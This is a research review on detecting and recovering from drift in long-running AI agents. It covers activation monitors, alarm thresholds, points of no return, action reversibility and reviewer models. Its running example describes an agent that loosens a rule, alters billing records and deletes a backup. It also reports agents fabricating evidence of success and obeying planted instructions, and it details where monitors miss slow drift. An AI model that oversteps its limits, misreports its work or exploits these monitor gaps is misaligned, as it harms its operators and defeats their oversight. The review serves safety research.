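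Changing weights are still mostly a future problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in March 2026 that frontier models' weights stay fixed after release, and that what looks like memory is a separate database. But a system can learn without new weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within the context, in an external store and in the weights. The first two are already common. Suppose the migration agent writes in its project notes at step 400 that it may fill in missing customer numbers. The next run will then start with the loosened rule, even though its weights are the same as those tested. The company can delete the note, but according to the Oxford article, nobody can reliably remove a learned habit from the weights.

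A monitor can also become less accurate when the model it monitors is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while further training did so in 43% to 54%. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, and it took little compute and no new labels. Duan's probes classified prompts rather than agents' steps, but a company that trains its agent further on its own code should assume that an activation probe needs retesting.

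### Gao's audit of activation monitors

How far a good offline score supports a working alarm is the subject of an audit by Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. It requires an evaluator to settle eight matters before making any claim about a monitor. Applied to the migration, they might look like this:

| Part of the contract | What the evaluator must settle | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
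| Target | What the score predicts | The agent will alter a billing record |
| Observability | What information a rival monitor could also read | The original instruction and every command and output so far |
| Identity | Which cases are too closely related to appear in both training and test data | Repeated runs on the same database |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | Before each command runs |
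| Unit | What a false alarm counts against | The whole run |
| Comparator | Which simpler monitor it must beat | A text classifier reading the same prefix |
| Calibration | Which data and rule set the threshold | Earlier harmless migrations, kept out of training |
| Cost | What monitoring and interruptions cost | Computing time and an engineer's time for each alarm |

The choice of baseline matters because a model computes its activations from the text it reads. An ideal reader of the same text could in principle do just as well as a monitor that uses the activations, so the comparison should test whether activations add anything to an ordinary text monitor.

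Gao then separates three levels of claim. The weakest, "representation accessibility", means that a probe can rank new cases using information in the activations. "Restricted predictive value" means that the activations also improve on the comparator. "Alarm-policy validity" requires a threshold, fixed in advance, that keeps false alarms within a set limit on new data and catches enough of the bad cases. The test must include enough cases to establish both. None of the three claims shows that acting on the alarms helps.

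The audit covers four benchmarks. The table gives results for a monitor that combines text and activations. Gao required the monitor to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both budgets.

| Benchmark | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | Restricted predictive value |
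| LASR | The model will refuse | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | Restricted predictive value |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 3% | 58%, with 20% false alarms | Representation accessibility |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold | Representation accessibility |

At the 5% budget, activations raised detection from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to set a threshold for either budget.

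AgentDojo is the closest of the four to live monitoring of an agent's actions. It places an attacker's instructions in a tool's output, and the monitor has to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent will follow them. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm against the case if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. A secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The threshold had to be above the scores of almost all the harmless calibration cases, and no unsafe attempt in the test scored that high.

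Gao set the thresholds for the main activation monitor and the combined monitor to give 10% false alarms on 100 calibration cases, but on 75 test cases the rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. Both sets used the same agent and type of attack, but the test cases had new user tasks. A threshold based on last month's migrations could also produce too many false alarms on this month's.

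Choosing the monitor with the best AUROC can also make the alarms worse. On LASR, Gao retrained a monitor to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test data and a similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse.

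The audit is good evidence that a high AUROC does not guarantee a working alarm, but its limits make it weak evidence about how often activation monitors fail. Both agent benchmarks used activations from a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, and AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The results also depend heavily on treating each case's ten attempts as one unit. When Gao counted only one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt used. The analyses of the other two benchmarks were retrospective, and none of the four tests covers gradual drift over hundreds of steps.

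### Which offline evidence carries over

Offline evaluations seem most reliable for comparing agents. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in production, even when the tests misjudged how often they would misbehave. Such comparisons assume that the tests resemble the real work, including its length. Failing a test also shows that the agent is capable of that failure. Passing is weaker evidence, because the agent may have recognised the test or never met the situation that causes the failure.

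Estimating failure rates accurately requires realistic conditions as well as realistic tasks. Williams and colleagues calculated that if their simulation had matched the production environment perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For the migration, that means rehearsing on a full copy of the database, with the same tools and permissions, for long enough that the agent's context is compacted several times.

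A threshold carries over only if the calibration runs are exchangeable with the live ones and the evaluator counted false alarms in the unit the company cares about. The company can partly check this in use. If a threshold meant to give false alarms in 10% of harmless runs gives them in 20%, the engineers investigating the alarms will notice. Investigating alarms won't reveal missed drift, so the company also has to review a sample of the runs that raised no alarm. It should recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the compaction settings or what the agent keeps in memory.

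Offline accuracy scores can't establish that intervening will help. To test that, the company needs to run a pilot of the same migrations on copied databases, with and without the monitor's interventions. It should count lost invoices separately from runs that only failed to finish.

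## When drift becomes irrecoverable

At step 600 of the migration, the agent has altered live invoices, but the old backup still exists. Whether the drift is irrecoverable depends on who is trying to recover, by what means and with how much effort. The agent will probably never repair the invoices unprompted, but an engineer could restore them from the backup within an hour. If the agent had also emailed altered invoices to customers, nobody could recall the emails.

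### Four kinds of recovery

The most limited kind of recovery is self-correction, in which the agent notices and repairs its mistake without help. The agent has effectively lost this ability once it would almost never recover by continuing from its current context. In the migration, that may happen as early as step 400, because the agent now believes that the rule permits its repair script and has no reason to look for a mistake.

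A person or a program can also save the task by restarting the agent or rolling it back to an earlier step. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues explain in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) that whether a rollback works depends on what the agent has done since the drift began. If the agent has only read from its environment and drifted because of a chance mistake, resetting its message history is enough. If something in the environment caused the drift, such as a misleading document in a mailbox, the agent will encounter it again, so it needs a warning. If the agent has changed its environment, resetting its history doesn't undo those changes.

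Rolling the migration agent back to step 399 would leave it with the same loosened summary, so it might well reinterpret the rule again. If the company waited until step 600 to roll it back, the altered invoices would also still be in the live table, and the agent would have no record of altering them. If a migration takes at least 600 steps and the company has allowed 1,000 in total, an agent that starts over after step 400 cannot finish.

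Restoring the outside world means returning the affected records to their previous state, whoever does it. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write irreversible if no operation available to the agent at recovery time can restore the previous state from the information the agent then has. By this definition, a deletion can be irreversible even if an administrator could undo it from a copy kept in another building. Without such a copy, the company cannot restore the records from step 700 onward.

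Finally, people may need to correct the system itself by stopping it, changing its instructions or retraining it. The company keeps this ability throughout the migration, but could lose it if the agent learned to hide its conduct or resist changes, or if the loosened rule spread into stored notes and trained weights that nobody could fully clear. This loss would build up over many runs and updates, so counting steps within one run would not measure it.

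Any of these abilities can remain after the others are lost. If an agent deletes the only copy of a record and admits it at the next step, it has corrected its own conduct, but nobody can recover the record.

### The timing condition

A monitor warns in time only if

detection delay + response time < recovery window.

Suppose drift begins at step o, the alarm comes at step a, the response takes r more steps, and the point of no return is step n. The response finishes in time if (a − o) + r < n − o, which simplifies to a + r < n. Because o cancels out, the company needs to know which point of no return it is trying to act before, but not exactly when drift began.

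Response time can be measured as the number of steps the agent completes between an alarm and someone stopping it. At 20 seconds a step, the agent completes 90 steps during a 30-minute response. If the alarm went off at step 560, the migration agent would be stopped at step 650, while the company could still restore the invoices. With a 50-minute response, it would be stopped at step 710, ten steps after it deleted the backup. If the company wants the live invoices never to change, the point of no return is step 560 itself, and an alarm based on the script's output comes too late however quickly anyone responds.

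### The chance of success from each step

Self-correction is the easiest kind of recovery to measure, because a researcher can resume an agent many times from the same point in a failed run and count how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call this chance of success the prefix value:

V(hₜ) = Pr[ Y = 1 | hₜ, π, B − t ].

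Here hₜ is the task plus everything the agent has done and observed up to step t, π is the agent, B is the total number of steps it may take, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds. Before the first step, V is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, p. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The loss at step t, and that step's share of the total loss, are

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) and ρₜ = Δₜ / p.

The shares in a failed run add up to 1, and a negative share marks a partial recovery.

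Suppose the migration agent normally has an 80% chance of finishing with every invoice intact. If that chance falls to 30% at step 400, to 5% at step 560 and to zero at step 700, when the agent deletes the backup, those steps account for about 63%, 31% and 6% of the drop. Step 700 has the smallest share because by then the agent was very unlikely to use the backup. But the company could have used it, so for the company step 700 is the most important of the three.

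To measure V in real runs, Shen and colleagues had an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B try to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection drawn from real software projects, with a limit of 100 steps. They chose 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. For each run, they re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container, saved the state at intervals and resumed the agent from those states with new random seeds. They ran an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

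They define the point of no return as

t_pnr = min{ t : U(hₛ) ≤ ε for every s ≥ t },

where U is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on V, and ε is 0.15. In other words, the chance of success has to be at most 15%, with 95% confidence, at that step and at every later one. If eight continuations from a step all fail, the bound is still about 0.25. If 24 all fail it drops to about 0.10, which is low enough to certify the step.

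All 47 runs had a certified point of no return. It came a median of six steps after the decisive step, the step with the largest drop in V. In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of all the drops combined, which Shen and colleagues call a cliff. The other 30 showed erosion, where the loss is spread over several steps and there is no single bad step for a monitor to find. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full procedure recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time, so the point of no return is the more dependable measurement.

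The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, the agent had edited nothing before it. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Of the continuations started before that search, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it. The command itself was harmless, like the test on a scratch copy at step 400 of the migration.

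Someone reading the finished record often picks a step other than the decisive one. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. For 66% of the 162 labels, the measured chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only seven labels identified the decisive step, and 43 came after the point of no return. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten labels tested. Some of these steps may have caused small losses that the test missed, because with 16 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 0.18. A step can also be a real mistake without lowering the chance of success, if the agent would normally have corrected it.

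This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a monitor on such labels or act on them. Two of the reviewer models marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. In a calculation based on the measured curves, restarting the agent wherever a reviewer marked a mistake lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. Restarting at a better-chosen point raised it from 44% to 57%. That point is

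t_r = min{ t : R(x, B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ μ },

where R(x, B − t) is the chance that a fresh run of task x succeeds in the steps that remain, and μ is a margin of 0.10. When Shen and colleagues actually restarted the agent at these points, 39% of 240 fresh runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on. A restart can therefore be worthwhile well before self-correction becomes impossible.

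These figures depend on the agent and its step limit. About 31% of the continuations ran out of steps, so some points of no return reflect too few remaining steps rather than an irreparable mistake. The method also needs an exact copy of the environment, which the researchers could not rebuild for about a quarter of the runs they tried. A monitor cannot measure V directly on a live database, because that would require resuming the agent hundreds of times, but it could learn to estimate V from rehearsals.

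### How soon failed runs lock in

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that relies on human judgement instead of repeated continuations. It examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people then checked every run. The annotations mark the decisive error, the lock-in (the step after which the agent made no successful correction), and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Lock-in had occurred in half of the runs by about step 12. Among the runs that ever showed a visible sign, half had shown it by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

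The median recovery window was one step, even though the median error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. If three runs have errors at steps 3, 7 and 11 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 12, for example, the medians are also 7 and 12, but the windows are 9, 1 and 1 steps. In the actual data, 39% of runs locked in at the same step as the error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The timing condition has to hold in each run, and in about half of these runs only a monitor that reacted almost immediately could have met it.

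Lock-in here means only that the agent did not recover. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without an error message at step 2, and the agent began building a website in the wrong place. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, and the first error message came at step 23. Anyone who noticed could have moved the files in a minute. For a company with an engineer on call, the recovery window in such a run is far longer than the published figure.

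Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch these failures during a run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them successful, and asked whether each had already locked in. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time, but given only the task's name, it caught just 18.2% of the locked-in cases. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The improvement was largest for errors in which the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement, where the detection rate rose from 3% to 22%. Those errors made up 15% of the total and are the most similar in the study to the migration agent's error. This result supports giving a monitor its own copy of the original instructions.

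The monitor's median lead time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged at most 8.7% of failures in advance. This is only limited evidence against live monitoring, because the monitor had to judge whether lock-in had already happened, so an early warning would have counted as wrong. A monitor looking for the decisive error might do better, but it would have to tolerate many harmless errors, since 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one.

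A company should not rely on an agent's final report in place of a monitor. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in, the point at which the agent can no longer complete its task.

Shen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the exact steps that Zhao and colleagues' annotators chose. The annotators agreed well, but they had read the same draft, and their agreement does not show that the chance of success fell at the steps they chose. Both studies nevertheless place the decisive moment roughly a quarter of the way through a failed run.

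In a smaller test of trip-planning agents, lock-in also came before the visible mistake. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) kept the opening steps of failed runs and had a fixed model continue from there, to find the last step from which it could still satisfy the violated requirement. Of 20 cases they could label, 14 locked in partway through, four at the first step and two at the last. In a separate check of 27 plans that contradicted the information the agent had retrieved, the wrong value always first appeared when the agent wrote the final plan.

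### Lost tasks and lost goals

These studies measure when an agent can no longer complete its task, not when it stops being aligned. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug is usually still trying to fix it, and a run that can no longer succeed may break no rule. An agent can also break a constraint while still being likely to succeed. If success in the migration meant only passing the tests, V would stay close to 1 while the agent altered and deleted invoices. To measure constraint drift, Y would have to be 1 only if the tests passed and every invoice was unchanged.

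Nobody appears to have measured the point at which goal drift becomes irrecoverable. The closest evidence comes from the simulated investment fund, where Menon and colleagues found that only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after inheriting a history of 32 steps spent on a temporary goal. When that history was 16 steps long, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps. A longer history of pursuing the wrong goal seems to make recovery harder, but two lengths are too few to locate a threshold, and a model that has not recovered after ten steps might do so after 20.

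In another of their tests, the researchers let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched immediately. No new message announced the change, so the models that kept pursuing profit may not have detected it. A more explicit correction might have worked, as in an example from Dongre and colleagues where a reminder brought a model back within its word limit.

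Shen and colleagues' method could fill this gap. A researcher would resume a drifted agent many times from each step and count how often it returned to its assigned goal, first without help and then with a fixed reminder or a restored context. Each kind of help would have its own point of no return. An agent might stop correcting itself by step 20 but still respond reliably to a reminder at step 200. Until someone does this, a company has no measured deadline for correcting an agent's goal. The deadline it can most easily work out in advance is the one for damage to its own records.

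### Reading reversibility before each action

A monitor can estimate whether an action is reversible before the agent carries it out, without knowing whether the agent has drifted. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide actions into five classes according to what it would take to recover from them. Applied to the migration, the classes might look like this:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | In the migration |
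|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Counting invoices |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Changing a scratch copy after saving it |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Creating a table whose removal leaves a harmless trace |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Changing live invoices that only an administrator can restore |
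| R4, irreversible | Nothing would suffice | Never act alone | Deleting the last backup, or emailing customers |

An action belongs in R1 only if the full earlier state was recorded, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The class depends on the circumstances as well as the command. The same update to an invoice can be R1 if the old values are saved first and R4 if they are not. An action's class can also change later. If the agent deletes the backup at step 700, its earlier changes to the invoices become irreversible too. A classifier that considered only the deletion command might treat it as routine housekeeping.

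Undoing an action can do damage of its own. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added since. If customers had kept placing orders during the migration, restoring the old backup at step 650 would likewise wipe out the new invoices. Recovery would still be technically possible, but more invoices would be lost with every hour of delay.

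The classes are still a rough guide. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. In recorded benign runs, their default policy would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. If the migration had a similar mix of actions, someone would have to answer more than 200 requests in 1,000 steps, and might well approve the one at step 700 without reading it closely.

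The number of risky actions also depends on which tools an agent has. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines a task's reversibility ratio as the share of available tools that either change nothing or allow an exact undo. A company can calculate it before the run starts. If six of eight tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. The paper infers that at least a quarter of the actions in such a run should be impossible to undo exactly, but this assumes that the agent uses its tools about equally often. The ratio is also of little use for an agent whose only tool is a database tool that can both count invoices and delete them. For such an agent, the monitor has to classify each command instead of the tool.

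Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, compute a graded score instead. Their program looks for a sequence of actions, π, that would undo the proposed one, gives each step u in that sequence a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, and takes the lowest:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

An exact undo normally scores close to 1, a refund with a fee scores less, and a step that nobody can reverse scores 0. The program blocks the agent's action if it finds no sequence of steps to reverse it or if the score is below 0.80. In simulated customer-service tasks, this raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but often made the stronger models worse, because many legitimate requests involve actions that are hard to undo. The task score does not show how much harm the program prevented, so the experiment measures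 the drawbacks of blocking better than its benefits.

Checking whether actions are reversible complements measuring drift but cannot replace it. The repair script on the scratch copy at step 400 is fully reversible, so a reversibility check would not detect the agent's change of interpretation. The check can identify actions that close a recovery window, such as the deletion at step 700. If the software holds those actions until someone reviews them, the window stays open and a slower monitor can still meet the timing condition.

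### Whether corrections lose force

Correcting a system is a different problem from rescuing one run. In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explored what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned (behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, such as rounds of training or changes to its long-term memory. This would happen even if developers selected for apparent alignment each time, as long as their tests were fixed and unreliable.

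If alignment is a specific arrangement, undirected changes are more likely to lead away from it than towards it. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but a fixed test misses some of it. Misaligned systems that pass the test stay misaligned, and corrected systems may drift again, so undetected misalignment accumulates. Suppose that in each round 10% of the aligned systems drift and the tests catch 90% of those. Then 1% of the aligned systems become permanently misaligned each round, and after 50 rounds about 39% of all the systems are misaligned, even though the tests have become no worse.

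Clymer and colleagues also describe how the tests could get worse. In a toy model of training, each correction pushes the system towards alignment but also pushes the detector towards overrating the system's alignment, so later corrections respond to less and less of the real misalignment. This result depends on the model's assumptions, because alignment no longer fell to zero when they added a cost for distorting the detector. Such a cost is plausible if the detector relies on internal features that the system also needs for its work. In another toy model, with 10,000 systems, selection removed the ones that drifted quickly, and the aligned share fell only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

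The main weakness of the argument is that misalignment that passes every test is, like alignment, a specific arrangement. Drift would mostly lead to it only if there were many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and Clymer and colleagues know of no test of that claim. Their own experiment with repeated training was inconclusive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model drifted little, and misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, though it might describe more capable ones better.

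Other training experiments give mixed evidence. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained small open models to answer harmful requests and then to refuse them again. Both kinds of training became less effective over successive rounds, and the models also became less useful. This supports the idea that corrections become less effective, but drift into misalignment would be one-way only if misaligning a model stayed easy while correcting it became harder. By contrast, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that alignment training worked substantially faster the second time, even after other training had weakened the model's safe behaviour. Both studies used deliberate training on chosen examples, so neither reproduces the gradual, unplanned changes that the hypothesis describes.

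Corrections can also fail because they miss part of what has changed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a new description of itself as decisive and brief, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the original description. On a scale of how strongly the agent showed the new manner, it scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the correction, so 68% of the change remained. The test used one family of models and five tasks. A follow-up with two models from different companies also found that most of the change remained, but it used a fixed set of unrelated technical questions as the memory, so the extra text alone may have altered the answers.

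Tallam points out that in this case, restoring the description and clearing the memory would give the model exactly the same input as before the change. The agent could still be corrected because people could find and delete everything that had changed.

Tallam concludes that people should review a system as often as its deepest changeable part changes. If the migration agent adds to its memory after every run, checking its written instructions once a month would leave a loosened rule in place for every migration between checks.

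## Signals read from actions, text and written reasoning

A monitor without access to the model's activations can still read the agent's commands, their results and usually some of its text. Ordinary code can score a step in under a millisecond, while a reviewer model may take ten seconds. The faster signals mostly detect changes in the agent's behaviour or surroundings. At step 400 of the migration, the agent has decided that the rule about billing records permits its repair script, but neither its behaviour nor its surroundings have visibly changed.

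### Counts and checks in ordinary code

The signals that take the least compute are counts, such as how often the agent has repeated a command or how many changes it has made since it last looked at the data. They take so little that a program can update them after every step. Huang and colleagues added one such signal to PrefixGuard, their early-warning monitor, by checking whether customer-service agents read something between every two changes. Among situations that the monitor had grouped together, the risk of failure within three steps was about 10% if the agent had always done so and 31% if it had skipped a read.

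Code can also verify facts. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes checks for agents that gather figures and report a total. One check recomputes the total from the results that the agent's tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On 120 new runs, the two together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Comparing every invoice before and after the migration is a similar check. It would detect that one failure very reliably, but only after an invoice has changed.

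A precise check also helps the agent correct its mistakes. When a check failed, Dubey had the agent resume from the last step at which it had gathered facts. Retrying without any explanation corrected 16% of 55 wrong runs, compared with 45% when the agent was told which check had failed but not the right answer. Across 120 runs, this feedback raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and made no correct run wrong. These were mostly research tasks, so there was little to undo when the agent went back a few steps. Sending the migration agent back would not restore the invoices it had already altered.

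### Models of normal behaviour

A one-class monitor learns only from healthy runs and raises an alarm when a new run stops resembling them, so nobody has to collect or label failures. Dubey's version describes each step with 43 numbers, of which 32 represent the text and the rest cover the action, its timing, any error and the model's token probabilities. The token probabilities added almost nothing. A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. The monitor measures the prediction error and keeps a running total of the errors that are larger than normal, so small but persistent deviations can trigger an alarm. Fitting the network takes 1.7 seconds, and scoring takes under a millisecond per step, or less than a second for the whole migration.

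Dubey tested the method on 2,823 recorded runs, most of them by small, older models, and inserted most of the failures. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five sets that contained them. It caught at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document, because an agent working from the wrong document may behave normally.

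None of the monitors of this type that Dubey tried detected slow goal drift. When each step is easy to predict from the one before, the prediction errors stay too small to raise the running total. Suppose the total counts only the part of an error above 1.5. An abrupt change with an error of 4 adds 2.5 at once, while an agent that shifts gradually enough to keep every error at 1.2 adds nothing in 1,000 steps. These monitors would probably also miss step 400 of the migration, because healthy migrations test scripts on scratch copies too.

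A monitor's definition of normal also may not carry over to another model. A monitor fitted to one small model had an AUROC of 0.53 when applied to another on matching tasks, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. On 1,882 runs from another project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao's audit found the same gap between AUROC and detection rate for activation monitors. Part of the reason is that most of the failed runs ended within three steps of onset. The monitor caught 51% of failures where at least nine steps remained. This method therefore suits a 1,000-step run better than it suits the benchmarks, provided that the drift produces some surprise.

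### Scorers trained on how runs ended

PrefixGuard learns what tends to come before failure. It turns each step into a record with fields such as the tool, its arguments and the result, then assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 learned types. A small recurrent network then updates its estimate of the risk that the run will fail within the next H steps. A language model determines how to extract the fields once, in advance, so scoring a step requires no language model call. The computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the run.

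Training requires only the final result of each run. With H set to 3, the last few prefixes of a failed run count as dangerous and all earlier ones count as safe, even those that already contain the agent's decisive error. With no limit on H, every prefix of a failed run counts as dangerous.

Huang and colleagues used about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. They measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. A random scorer's AUPRC equals the share of prefixes that are dangerous. PrefixGuard beat four older methods in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Its average margin over the best of them was 12 to 22 points, depending on the benchmark. The table shows its alarms at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

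| Benchmark | Average steps | Caught, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Caught, no limit | Lead, no limit | False alarms, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9 | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 16 | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 32 | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% | 10% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 37 | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% | 11% |

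With the short horizon, many of these alarms probably come too late to help the agent recover. In the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, an alarm raised with a fifth of the run left would usually have come after lock-in. Lead times look much better without a horizon limit, but every task in the test data also appears in the training data, so the network may partly be recognising tasks that agents tend to fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured how it performs on new tasks or new agents.

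A general reviewer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged 200 prefixes at the three-step horizon. Its AUPRC ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, compared with 0.56 to 0.84 for PrefixGuard. This gap is limited evidence against reviewer models, because whether a run will fail within three steps depends on when it will stop. The trained network could learn this from thousands of examples, but the reviewer could not. Predicting failure within three steps is also a different task from recognising a broken rule.

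The main problem for the migration is the training data. The smallest of the four benchmarks supplied 4,233 training runs, and a company is unlikely to have thousands of migrations to learn from. It would also have to label each migration by whether the invoices had changed, not by whether the tests passed.

### Distance from the stated goal

A monitor can compare the agent's current work directly with the instruction. A simple method is to convert both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure the distance between them at each step. With a small embedding model, this takes far less compute than a call to a reviewer.

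*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* (2025) proposes a more elaborate measure for long conversations, the Intent Drift Score, which combines semantic, structural and temporal signals. Computing it takes time proportional to the length of the text, and it can handle a million tokens. On dialogue and planning benchmarks, the score correlated with human ratings at above 0.82 and identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words a text shares with a reference. Those two are weak baselines for this task because they were designed to judge translations and summaries.

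The score is prefix-monotone, meaning it never falls as the conversation continues, so an alarm stays on even if the agent moves on to something harmless. But if ordinary digressions raise the score a little, the increases will add up over 1,000 steps and may eventually set off a false alarm. Because the score never falls, it also can't show that a correction has worked.

Measuring distance from the goal seems better suited to detecting goal drift than lost constraints. The repair script is about invoices, customer numbers and the new system, so its text is close to the company's instruction. "Alter the billing records" is also close to "do not alter the billing records", which adds only two words. The evidence that it detects even goal drift is mixed. Dubey included similarity to the task in some versions of the monitor, but the only measurement tested that responded to slow drift was the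 run's consistency with itself, and it responded only weakly.

### A reviewer that judges each action

A reviewer model can apply a rule to a situation that nobody anticipated, which none of the signals that need less computation can do. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a reviewer for agents that operate a computer through its screen. DeAction judges each action before the agent carries it out. An action is acceptable if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, causes no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be acceptable.

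DeAction first checks each action quickly and approves it only if it is clearly a normal part of the task. Otherwise, it analyzes at more length whether the screen contains planted instructions, what the action means, what it would cause, and whether that outcome fits the user's aim. If DeAction rejects the action, the agent receives the analysis and proposes another action.

The test set for the reviewer had 2,264 human-labeled actions, 1,000 of them misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the reviewer, DeAction caught 77% of the misaligned actions, and 90% of its alarms were correct. For two earlier methods using the same model, only 56% and 61% of alarms were correct. In live tests with planted instructions, DeAction cut the attackers' success rate from 32–60% to 2–6%, depending on the agent. On ordinary tasks, the agents' success rates changed by between −2 and +5 percentage points.

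The 90% figure would not hold in a long run, because nearly half of the test actions were misaligned. The published figures imply that DeAction flagged about 7% of the acceptable actions. At that rate, it would raise about 70 false alarms during a migration with three bad steps. The rate might be lower on routine steps, but it would have to be much lower for an engineer to investigate every alarm.

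The misaligned actions also differed from those in the migration. More than half came from planted instructions, the type DeAction detected most easily. To get more examples of accidental harm, the researchers had an agent carry out an unwanted task, such as deleting a file, and spliced those actions into a normal run. The spliced actions appear suddenly, whereas the migration agent gives a reason before it acts.

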